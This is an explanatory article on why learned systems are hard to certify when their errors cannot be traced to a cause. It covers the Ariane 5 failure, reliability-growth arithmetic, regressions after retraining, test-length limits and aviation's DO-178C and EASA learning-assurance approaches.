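# Certifying Machine-Learning Systems Whose Errors Cannot Be Traced to a Cause

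## What does certification require, and why is a learned system called a black box?

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. Airliners, railway signalling and medical devices all go through some form of it before the public depends on them. Certifiers have traditionally relied on engineers to trace each error to its cause, remove the cause and show that they removed it. Machine learning makes this hard because the program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The behaviour comes from numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, which people cannot read the way they read a blueprint or code. Engineers call this opacity, and they call an opaque system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one produced the other.

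### What a certificate adds to a test

Certification is different from testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary shared by two international standards bodies, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. A laboratory that measures how often a camera system misses pedestrians has tested the system but not certified it. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain that evidence, such as a test or audit report, is collected first. Someone then decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the object meets the specified requirements. Only after that decision does someone issue a statement that it does, called an attestation. Certification is attestation by a third party, according to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's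 *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project.

A score of 99% therefore counts as a pass or a fail only after someone has written down what score the intended use needs and someone with the authority to decide has compared the two. Gaia-X's *Attestation* notes that, under the same ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement that the system passed conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee by itself.

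Trust is a separate concept. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "accepted dependence" and notes that the acceptance can be unthinking, or even unwilling where the user has no alternative. A pilot can trust an uncertified device and distrust a certified one. Certification should supply a justification for the dependence. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a certification proposal from the inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) write "reliance" instead of "trust" because they associate "reliability" more closely with technical products and because "trust" has different meanings in other fields, such as cryptography.

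ISO/IEC distinguish assessment by the provider of the object (first party), by someone with a user's interest in it (second party), and by someone independent of the provider who has no such interest (third party). Their examples of the second party include government purchasing bodies and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. Read literally, that would leave a defence ministry or an aviation regulator unable to "certify" anything, because both would count as second parties. Practitioners use the word more loosely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, uses it in a broad sense that need not involve an outside authority.

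The amount of evidence an authority requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers sort failures into levels of severity, as Avižienis and colleagues describe, and generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. Lower limits are harder to verify, because a few hundred trials reveal a lot about a failure that happens once in fifty uses but almost nothing about one that happens once in ten million. In the American system, according to the StandardsPortal guide *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, the risk of non-compliance determines how rigorous the assessment and how independent the assessor must be, though too much assessment adds cost and delay. Aviation uses grades from A, the strictest, to E. Winter and colleagues propose four levels of criticality for machine learning. In 2021 they offered to certify only low-risk applications, and they considered autonomous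 robots that share a workspace with people to be still some time away.

### Fault, error and failure in an ordinary bug

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the service the system delivers. When a component fails, its failure becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it, which can cause errors and failures there in turn.

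The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows the whole chain from fault to error to failure. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The fault was that the conversion had no protection against larger values. It had stayed dormant on the earlier Ariane 4, whose trajectory never produced such a high value. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the number overflowed (the error) and the computer in the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, did the same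 about 0.05 seconds later and then sent diagnostic data instead of attitude data (the failure). The main computer interpreted the diagnostic data as flight readings and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Investigators then recovered both units from the debris, read out the memory, checked the code, and later reproduced the chain of events in simulation with the real trajectory. They traced the line of code to a decision by the software's designers, who had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow and protected four. The designers left the other three unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80%, and because they reasoned, wrongly for one of the three, that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

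The conversion belonged to an alignment function that does its main work before lift-off. Ariane 4 kept the function running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this, but the project kept the requirement to run the function in flight for the sake of commonality. The Board's first recommendation was to switch the function off at lift-off. The leftover requirement is a strong candidate for the root cause in the usual sense, which is the earliest correctable condition without which the failure would not have happened.

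Such a search depends on what engineers call traceability, which means documented links from each requirement to the part of the system that implements it and the test that checks it. The links were imperfect in this case. The Board found no direct reference in the source code to the reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Other bugs are harder to trace. Avižienis and colleagues write that most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are "elusive" because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that engineers struggle to reproduce. Still, an investigator who completes the search finds an instruction, and usually a person who had a reason for writing it.

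### How training produces the parameters

Suppose the engineers had used a neural network to estimate the rocket's attitude instead. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function (replacing negative totals with zero, say) and passes the answer on. The weights are the parameters. The most common way to set them, which practitioners call supervised learning, goes roughly like this:

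1. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with the right answer. Here an input would be a set of sensor readings and the answer would be the rocket's true attitude.
2. They choose the number and arrangement of the units and give the weights random starting values.
3. The program runs a batch of inputs through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. This measure is the loss, L.
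4. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with θ for the full set of weights and η for the step size, the new θ is θ − η∇L(θ).
5. The program repeats this over the whole set of examples, usually many times, and the engineers then check the network on examples that they kept out of training.

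People write the training procedure, which produces the weights. According to Delseny and colleagues, instructions determine how conventional software behaves, while data determine how a learned system behaves. No weight has a name, a unit or a comment, and no requirement sets its value at 0.37 rather than 0.41. A typical weight also contributes to the answers for many different inputs, so nobody can assign it a single function.

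Delseny and colleagues list three gaps between the function that engineers want and the one that training produces: the chosen type of network may be unable to express the wanted function exactly, the examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the step-by-step adjustment may not find the best available weights. (Statisticians also call these gaps "errors", in a sense unrelated to the chain above.) All three are present even when everyone has done the job properly, so a network can give a wrong output without anyone having made a mistake comparable to the unprotected conversion.

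### Where the tracing stops

Suppose this imaginary network makes the same error. It reports a large deviation that has not occurred, and the main computer swings the nozzles. The investigators have the sensor readings and the weights, so they rerun the calculation and get the same wrong number. Working backwards, they find that the output was large because certain units in the last layer had large values, that those values came from certain units in the layer before, and so on back to the sensors. Every multiplication is correct, and so is the short program that runs the network, which also produced all the good answers.

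The terms "error" and "fault" become hard to apply here. An error is a wrong internal state, but nobody specified what value a unit in the fourth layer should have, so the investigators cannot call its value wrong. A fault is the cause of an error, and there are too many candidates, because changing any of thousands of weights might have corrected this output and would also have changed the outputs for other inputs. The investigators cannot trace the wrong output past the weights to a requirement.

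The investigators might well discover that the training examples contained no Ariane 5 trajectories. A good hypothesis would be that this gap caused the failure, and they could test it by adding some of those trajectories and retraining. But retraining can change every weight at once, so it produces a new network rather than the old one with a known defect removed.

Has anyone found "the cause" in this story? It depends which of four things the word refers to.

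- The computation is the arithmetic that turned this input into this output. Winter and colleagues stress that engineers can in principle reproduce all of it if they stored the input. Some networks also carry an internal state over from earlier inputs, and for those the investigators need a record of that state too.
- The training data are the examples that pushed the weights to their present values. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways in which data lead to unpredictable outputs: the examples cover some region of possible inputs poorly, or the network fits its examples so closely that it goes astray between them.
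- The development decision is the human choice that let the problem through. On Ariane 5, the partners agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. In machine learning it may be something as basic as a developer who reports the score on the training examples as if it were the score on fresh ones, a slip that Winter and colleagues mention.
- The conditions of use are the circumstances that brought the problem out, such as Ariane 5's faster build-up of speed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the example of vision systems that fail to recognise objects in new lighting, from new angles or against new backgrounds.

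For the real Ariane 5, the Board could connect its findings. An instruction overflowed on a trajectory that nobody had analysed because of an earlier agreement. For the network, investigators can obtain the full computation and may find the decision and the conditions in logs and minutes, but they cannot establish how these are connected. If a manufacturer says that unusual lighting "caused" a misidentification, it has named a condition of use but has not identified what in the network reacts to light in that way, so it cannot say which other scenes will set off the same reaction.

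### Access and understanding

Some specialists reject the term "black box". Winter and colleagues argue that the public is mistaken and that networks are really "glass boxes", because a developer can look inside and follow every number down to the last bit. They have a point, and this access matters for certification because it lets an assessor audit the training procedure and analyze the resulting function mathematically. If the box were truly sealed, the assessor could only try inputs, and could not try them all.

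But the same authors concede that the operations interact in ways too complex for people to comprehend the whole decision process, and that a computation can be reproducible without being interpretable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, from the other camp, similarly say that even a system's creators, who have the code, the weights and the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision. The two camps hardly disagree about the facts. One is discussing access, which the investigators of the imaginary rocket had in full, and the other is discussing understanding.

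Fernández Llorca and colleagues call a model interpretable when people can readily follow the reasoning behind its outputs. Explainability is the broader ability to give people usable information about how a system reached an output, often through a separate method applied afterwards. The term "traceability" can mislead, because writers on machine learning also use it to mean keeping records of data and processing steps. A developer can log every training step and still have no link from a requirement to a weight.

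Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three sources of opacity that people tend to lump together. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the system to itself. Access to the model removes it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code, let alone a network. Access alone does not help them, but they can hire or train someone who can use it. The third comes from the scale of the models and their mathematical form, which does not match the way people reason. It remains even when an expert has every file. The forum post *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". It counts possession of the weights as a reason for hope and the slow pace of interpretability research as a reason against it.

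## Why does a certifier need to know the cause of an error?

When a system fails in testing, the certifier has to judge how it will behave in use, and knowing the cause of the failure helps. Engineers who know the cause can aim a repair at it, estimate which other inputs and which other copies of the system it affects, and judge whether a backup would fail at the same moment. They also have a reason to keep the test results from before the repair. Without the cause, they have to do more testing instead, and for the most demanding uses nobody can run enough tests.

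Because the Ariane 5 investigators traced the failure to one line of code, they knew what to repair and could predict the same failure on any trajectory with too much horizontal velocity, including ones nobody had flown. They also knew that an identical backup gave no protection. And since the repair would change so little code, they could argue that most earlier tests of the unit were still valid.

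Nobody could do this for the imaginary attitude network. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military systems from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that a tester who sees a failure has to work out whether a rare case defeated a sound decision rule or a bad rule failed predictably. Without knowing the cause, the tester cannot tell which happened or, if the rule is bad, what needs fixing. Successes raise the same problem, because a lucky blunder can look like a brilliant choice. The guide also warns that testers cannot infer how a black box will behave in scenarios they have not tried.

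### Putting a number on a repair

Engineers can estimate how much a repair will help. *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for weapons developers, describes the US military's method. Testers report a failure mode, the mechanism behind a failure. Engineers analyse its root cause and propose a correction, which managers approve. Modes that managers decide to leave alone, perhaps because they are in a bought-in component, are called A-modes, and those they decide to correct are called B-modes.

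A correction rarely removes a mode completely. The fix effectiveness factor, d, is the fraction of the mode's failure rate that the correction removes, so a factor of 0.7 leaves 30% of the original rate. If a test of T hours produced N_A failures from A-modes and N_i failures from each B-mode i, the simplest estimate of the failure rate after the repairs is

r = [N_A + Σ(1 − d_i)N_i] / T

Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours, each time through a different failure mode, and every repair has an effectiveness of 0.8. Engineers repair only the failures they can trace.

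| Failures traced and repaired | Calculation | Failures per hour | Mean hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 1,000 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 2 | (8 + 0.2 × 2) / 1,000 | 0.0084 | 119 |
| 8 | (2 + 0.2 × 8) / 1,000 | 0.0036 | 278 |

The example is simplified. Real repairs differ in effectiveness, and ten failures are a small sample. The calculation assumes that engineers make all the repairs after the test and that no repair creates a new failure mode. It also leaves out every mode that has not yet appeared.

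A newer model in the handbook, the AMSAA-Crow projection, adds the missing term for unseen modes. This term is the average fix effectiveness multiplied by the rate at which new B-modes are still appearing when the test ends. In the example, the eight traced failures came from eight different modes. If new modes are still appearing at that steady rate, the extra term is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 failures per 1,000 hours. The estimate becomes 2 + 1.6 + 6.4 = 10, the same as before the repairs, because so many faults remain that repairing eight makes no visible difference. If new modes were appearing at only half their average rate by the end of the test, the estimate would be 6.8 failures per 1,000 hours.

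The handbook's own example, a simulated system with 42 failures in 400 hours, falls between these extremes. The system failed 0.105 times an hour during the test. The predicted rate after repairs is 0.0446 failures an hour by the simple calculation and about 0.066 by the newer one. So tracing failures to their causes is useful when testing has already exposed most of the modes that cause frequent failures, and much less useful when a system has many modes that each cause failures only rarely.

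The calculation also depends on the basis for the effectiveness factor of 0.8. The Department of Defense acknowledges that these factors are often subjective, and warns that factors not based on solid root-cause analysis can significantly degrade the accuracy of the estimate. An engineer who has found an unprotected conversion and added a range check can defend a high factor, but one who has retrained a network after an unexplained failure has no comparable basis for choosing 0.8 or any other number.

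The true figure could even be negative. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones. They reject both approaches for safety-critical systems, because the harm from a bad repair is "unbounded". The only way they see to gain confidence that a repair has not added a fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing one. They were writing about ordinary programs, and they report that in some large ones, repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better. Knowing the cause of an error is therefore a reason to expect a repair to help, but not proof that it will.

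### Why retraining is not a local repair

A programmer who adds a range check changes a few lines and can list the routines that use the result. Retraining can change every weight, so engineers cannot make a similar list of what it affects. They can add training examples that resemble the failed case, but Porter and colleagues warn that this carries little guarantee of solving the problem and may disrupt previously stable behaviour.

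A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its weights define the boundaries between categories, and an input's margin reflects how clearly the right category beats the others. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that a slight shift in a boundary can turn even a confident, correct answer into a wrong one, and that small margins make this more likely. Researchers call it a negative flip when the old model was right and the new one is wrong.

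Negative flips are common. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey instead. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the answers, the older models in five updates had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed. The newer models failed on 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update. On MBPP, a second programming set, the newer models failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that their predecessors had solved.

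These percentages do not transfer directly to a flight computer. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and ran without an explicit reasoning mode. Their developers had also changed far more between releases than an engineer would change to correct one error. But the study does show that we can infer little about individual cases from an improved average.

A certifier would like to know which cases to test again. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of flips, such as low confidence by the new model or a large difference between the probabilities that the two models assigned to an answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Some flips occurred on questions that were not difficult for the old model, so retesting only the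 borderline cases would miss them.

Average scores can hide the errors an update introduces. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example in which two updates produce the same overall change in accuracy. One breaks one in ten of the earlier results, while the other breaks three in ten but also corrects more of the old mistakes. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator who relied on the results that broke.

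Developers can reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that starts with a strict limit on the flip rate, even zero, and then relaxes it into an additional training objective. Other methods keep the old model running alongside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* notes that protecting the old categories can make the model worse at the new ones. Reducing flips on the examples developers have also does not show what happened on other examples.

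After the network is retrained, the certifier can have the saved tests run again to see which results have changed. This costs little if a computer does it. Flight hours and field trials are much more expensive to repeat, and they are often the evidence that most closely resembles real use. If engineers keep retraining until the network passes the saved tests, they have fitted it to those tests, which then no longer provide independent evidence about how it behaves on other inputs.

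Porter and colleagues advise the US military not to adopt systems that keep learning during operations, because each change would require new tests of both new and old behaviour. They prefer to record new experiences, retrain periodically and test each version before release. Each version still needs its own evidence, but periodic retraining keeps the number of versions manageable.

### Starting the count again

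Suppose a network has an unknown probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, testers need enough trials without a failure that a network at the limit would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n for large n. With no failures in 300 trials, the limit is about 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that the network fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

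If one failure occurs and nobody changes the network, the same standard requires about 47,000 trials in total, so the testers can continue. If the engineers retrain it, the 30,000 trials were run on a different network and the count restarts at zero. If they can trace the error and repair only the part that caused it, they may avoid some of the retesting by showing that most of the old trials never used that part.

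Some systems can't practically be tested for long enough to complete even the first count. Civil aviation has long used a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the limit is less strict than it sounds, especially since an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

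Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units on test at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

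Butler and Finelli then asked whether reliability-growth models could shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs already removed. In one experimental program, removing successive bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. They calculated that, if this trend continued perfectly and engineers could diagnose every bug, reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Knowing the causes of errors makes repairs more efficient, but it does not make testing practical at this level of reliability.

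Testers find frequent faults early and rare ones late. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution. They also analysed a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. To reach even odds on a billion hours, this observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Someone who tests for less time must already have strong grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or a long record with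 similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought these grounds helped, but not enough to make up for the missing test hours.

Computers have since become much faster. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulation had made very long tests feasible, but considered their basic message still valid. With such tests, the doubt is whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct. This problem is acute for a camera system, because its simulator must reproduce whatever features of the real world the network reacts to, and nobody has a list of those features.

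### Backups that might fail together

Engineers usually reach extreme reliability by combining several less reliable parts. If three programs vote and each is wrong once in a million runs, the system is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same run. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if the programs run once a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in a hundred million when they fail independently, but could be as high as about one in a hundred when they don't.

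Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns when the units have separate housings and power supplies. Butler and Finelli found no similar justification for assuming that design faults are independent. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure is a sign that the next may fail too.

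Testing cannot easily show whether software versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur a thousand times more often than they would if the versions failed independently. Testers could still run the system for 100 years and probably see no joint failure.

An unexplained error makes it hard to judge whether a backup system would fail at the same time. If engineers trace a wrong answer to a cracked sensor, they can reasonably expect the backup to work. If they trace it to missing training examples, they can check whether the backup's training data has the same gap. If they can't find the cause, even a second network built by another team might share the weakness, so the certifier has little basis for multiplying the two failure probabilities to estimate how often both will fail.

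### Where counting failures is enough

This arithmetic poses little difficulty when the reliability target is modest. Testers can realistically run 30,000 trials on a system that sorts parcels or reads number plates, and a user who can tolerate one error in 10,000 may not need to know why each error happens. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini likewise deny ever setting a universal numerical limit. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

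Designers can also plan a system so that its software needs only modest reliability. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection had to provide any further reliability required. They also mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

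Systems that receive inputs infrequently can also be tested in less time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target would take about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and by the same calculation its testing would take more than a million years.

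Counting still depends on conditions that are easy to violate. The system must not change after the test, and somebody must be able to recognise a wrong answer. The trials must also be independent, and consecutive frames of one video are not, even if there are 30,000 of them. Above all, the test inputs must resemble those in use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no way to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

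High test accuracy can be misleading, as an example from Porter and colleagues shows. A machine that checks routes for mines is tested on 100 mined and 100 clear routes. It detects 99 of the mined routes and correctly passes 95 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 97%. But if only one in a hundred routes in the field is mined, just 17% of the machine's warnings there will be correct.

Analysts can correct for this change because they know that the share of mined routes differs between the test and the field, and they can put the new share into the calculation. But suppose the machine's misses cluster on some feature that nobody has identified, such as wet gravel. The analysts would then need to know how much wet gravel the new routes have, and they would have no reason to check.

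## Where does aviation certification fail to fit neural networks?

Civil aviation authorities have known for decades that nobody can test flight-control software long enough to show that it almost never fails. They set numerical failure limits for hardware, but they judge software by how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it. Most of the evidence consists of documented links between written requirements and readable code, and developers of neural networks cannot supply many of those links.

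### How aviation traces software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. Safety engineers first work out what a software failure could do to the aircraft. The worst effect determines the software's assurance level, which sets how many objectives the developers have to meet.

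| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic (deaths, usually loss of the aircraft) | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous (serious injuries, large loss of safety margin) | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major (much heavier crew workload, possible injuries) | 62 | Every statement |
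| D | Minor (slightly heavier workload) | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

The biggest drop in what developers must show comes between levels C and D. At level D, they still have to write requirements and test the program against them, but they no longer have to show that the detailed design and source code are correct.

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it descends below 1,000 feet with the landing gear up. At levels A to C the work goes like this:

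1. System engineers write that requirement and assign it to the software.
2. Software engineers turn it into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do (sound the alarm within half a second, say), and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from.
3. A programmer writes the code. Here it is one instruction: if the altitude is below 1,000 feet and the gear is up, sound the alarm.
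4. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and run them.

The developers record the links in both directions. An inspector can follow them down the chain to check that nobody dropped a requirement, and up from any line of code to find which requirement it serves.

Testers then measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests exercised. One test at 900 feet with the gear up runs every statement in the example, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A needs three tests: 900 feet with the gear up, 900 feet with the gear down, and 1,100 feet with the gear up. Together they show that the altitude and the gear position can each change the result. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code nobody asked for.

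Coverage has limits even in ordinary software. Any test with a normal value would have run Ariane 5's unprotected conversion without triggering the error, and testers would have counted the line as covered.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the developers want a program that finds the runway in a camera image. They can write the top-level requirement but not the more detailed ones below it, because nobody can specify what a runway looks like in terms of pixels. That is why they use a neural network, and they collect thousands of labelled images to train it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes the intended behaviour as emerging implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. If none of the images shows a runway under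 snow, a requirement is missing, but there is no document in which a reviewer would notice the gap.

Neural networks also break the link from requirement to implementation. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for networks, noting that neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and could be the same whether the network finds runways or recognises cats. Its developers could trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the weights" without learning anything about how the network finds runways.

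Structural coverage fails for a similar reason. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A network with random weights would also score 100% on that test, even though it could not find a runway. Coverage therefore no longer distinguishes thorough tests from useless ones, and testers lose their usual way of finding unintended behaviour.

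The usual reference for this diagnosis is the *Statement of Concerns*, published in April 2021 by a joint committee on AI. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up the committee in 2019 with members from industry, the authorities and universities. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), summarise the statement as three differences from conventional engineering. Machine-learning engineers start from data rather than from knowledge such as requirements. Nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model, whereas people design conventional software for others to read. The low-level design that a machine produces also has no direct link to functional requirements, to which programmers can trace conventional source code.

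Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) raised the problem a year before the committee did, in *AFE 87 Final Report*, which presents the results of an industry project on machine learning at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute in Texas. Bezzecchi and colleagues credit both documents with the concerns, which they say EASA and the FAA have endorsed. The FAA writes on its website, in *Technical Discipline*, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

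Pilots and manufacturers disagree about what to do, though both want AI treated like other systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI certified "to the same standards as any other system", and therefore considers black boxes unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems and air traffic control. The American manufacturers' association AIA argues that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. The pilots want the same kind of evidence as for other systems, while the manufacturers want the same limit on risk. This difference mattered little for conventional software, because developers satisfied the authorities that the risk was acceptable by following DO-178C. But the developer of a neural network might meet the limit on risk and still be unable to supply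 the evidence.

### What learning assurance puts in its place

EASA proposes replacing the existing evidence with what it calls learning assurance. In a March 2024 concept paper, it defines this as planned, systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting component must also meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data and tolerate disturbances.

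Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which turns the drawing into a W. Roughly, the work runs as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the component that contains the network, and define its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it has to handle. For a camera system these might include brightness, contrast and blur as well as the weather.
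2. They collect and label data to cover that domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, for adjusting the model and for the final test.
3. They train the network and examine the result. Cofer lists three checks: how it handles inputs that fall between the training examples, whether a small disturbance causes a large change in output, and how it behaves near the edge of the domain.
4. They convert the trained network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. DO-178C still applies to the resulting software.
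5. They test the component inside the complete system, against the requirements they started from.

The domain in step 1 partly makes up for the missing requirements. An inspector who sees "snow" on the list can ask for the pictures of snow, but the developers have to think of snow first. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, complain that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. They devised their own procedure for defining the domain, tried it on a collision-avoidance system, and got a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use. They warn that the procedure covers only some of EASA's objectives and would not make a complete case for certification. A list of conditions is also much harder to complete for a camera than for collision avoidance.

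EASA's definition of learning assurance covers errors in the learning process, such as wrong labels or test images that leaked into the training set. A network can give a wrong output even when nobody has made such an error. EASA deals with these outputs through the definition's other part, a required level of performance, which allows some wrong outputs if they are rare enough. An assessor can therefore find every objective met and still have no explanation for a particular wrong output.

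EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough, and it has separate measures for the risk that remains when nobody can understand the model's inner workings. Because the agency has little operating experience with learned systems and lacks accepted methods for the strictest levels, it will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only up to level C. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, the limit is level D.

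Aviation rules sometimes let designers build a function from independent units and develop some of them to a lower assurance level than the whole function needs, which is a common way to reduce the certification burden. EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning component for now. That seems right, because it is hard to tell whether two networks would fail together.

### Which records lead to a cause?

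The runway detector could pass all of this, enter service and then fail to detect a runway. EASA wants the developers to have kept several kinds of record, which differ a lot in how much they would help an investigator explain the failure.

Investigators would look first at the flight recorder. EASA wants it to hold enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, stored on board in memory that survives the crash and keeps its contents without power. The recordings should also reveal any breakdown in communication between the system and the crew. With the images and an exact copy of the network, investigators could rerun the calculation and tell whether the camera delivered a bad picture, the network misread a good one, or the crew never got the warning. They could trace a bad picture to a cause such as a cracked lens, but if the network misread a clear picture,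 the recordings would show that the failure was inside the network without explaining why it happened.

They would next check the development records. EASA's objectives require developers to trace data from their origin through every processing step. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe records that trace each version of a model from raw data to the installed product, and write that engineers can use them to identify the root causes of anomalies. This is true for some anomalies. The records could show that a contractor labelled 400 evening pictures wrongly, that a mechanic loaded last year's model, or that the conversion for the aircraft's computer rounded some numbers too coarsely. The last two are ordinary faults, and engineers can confirm them by installing the right version and running the picture again.

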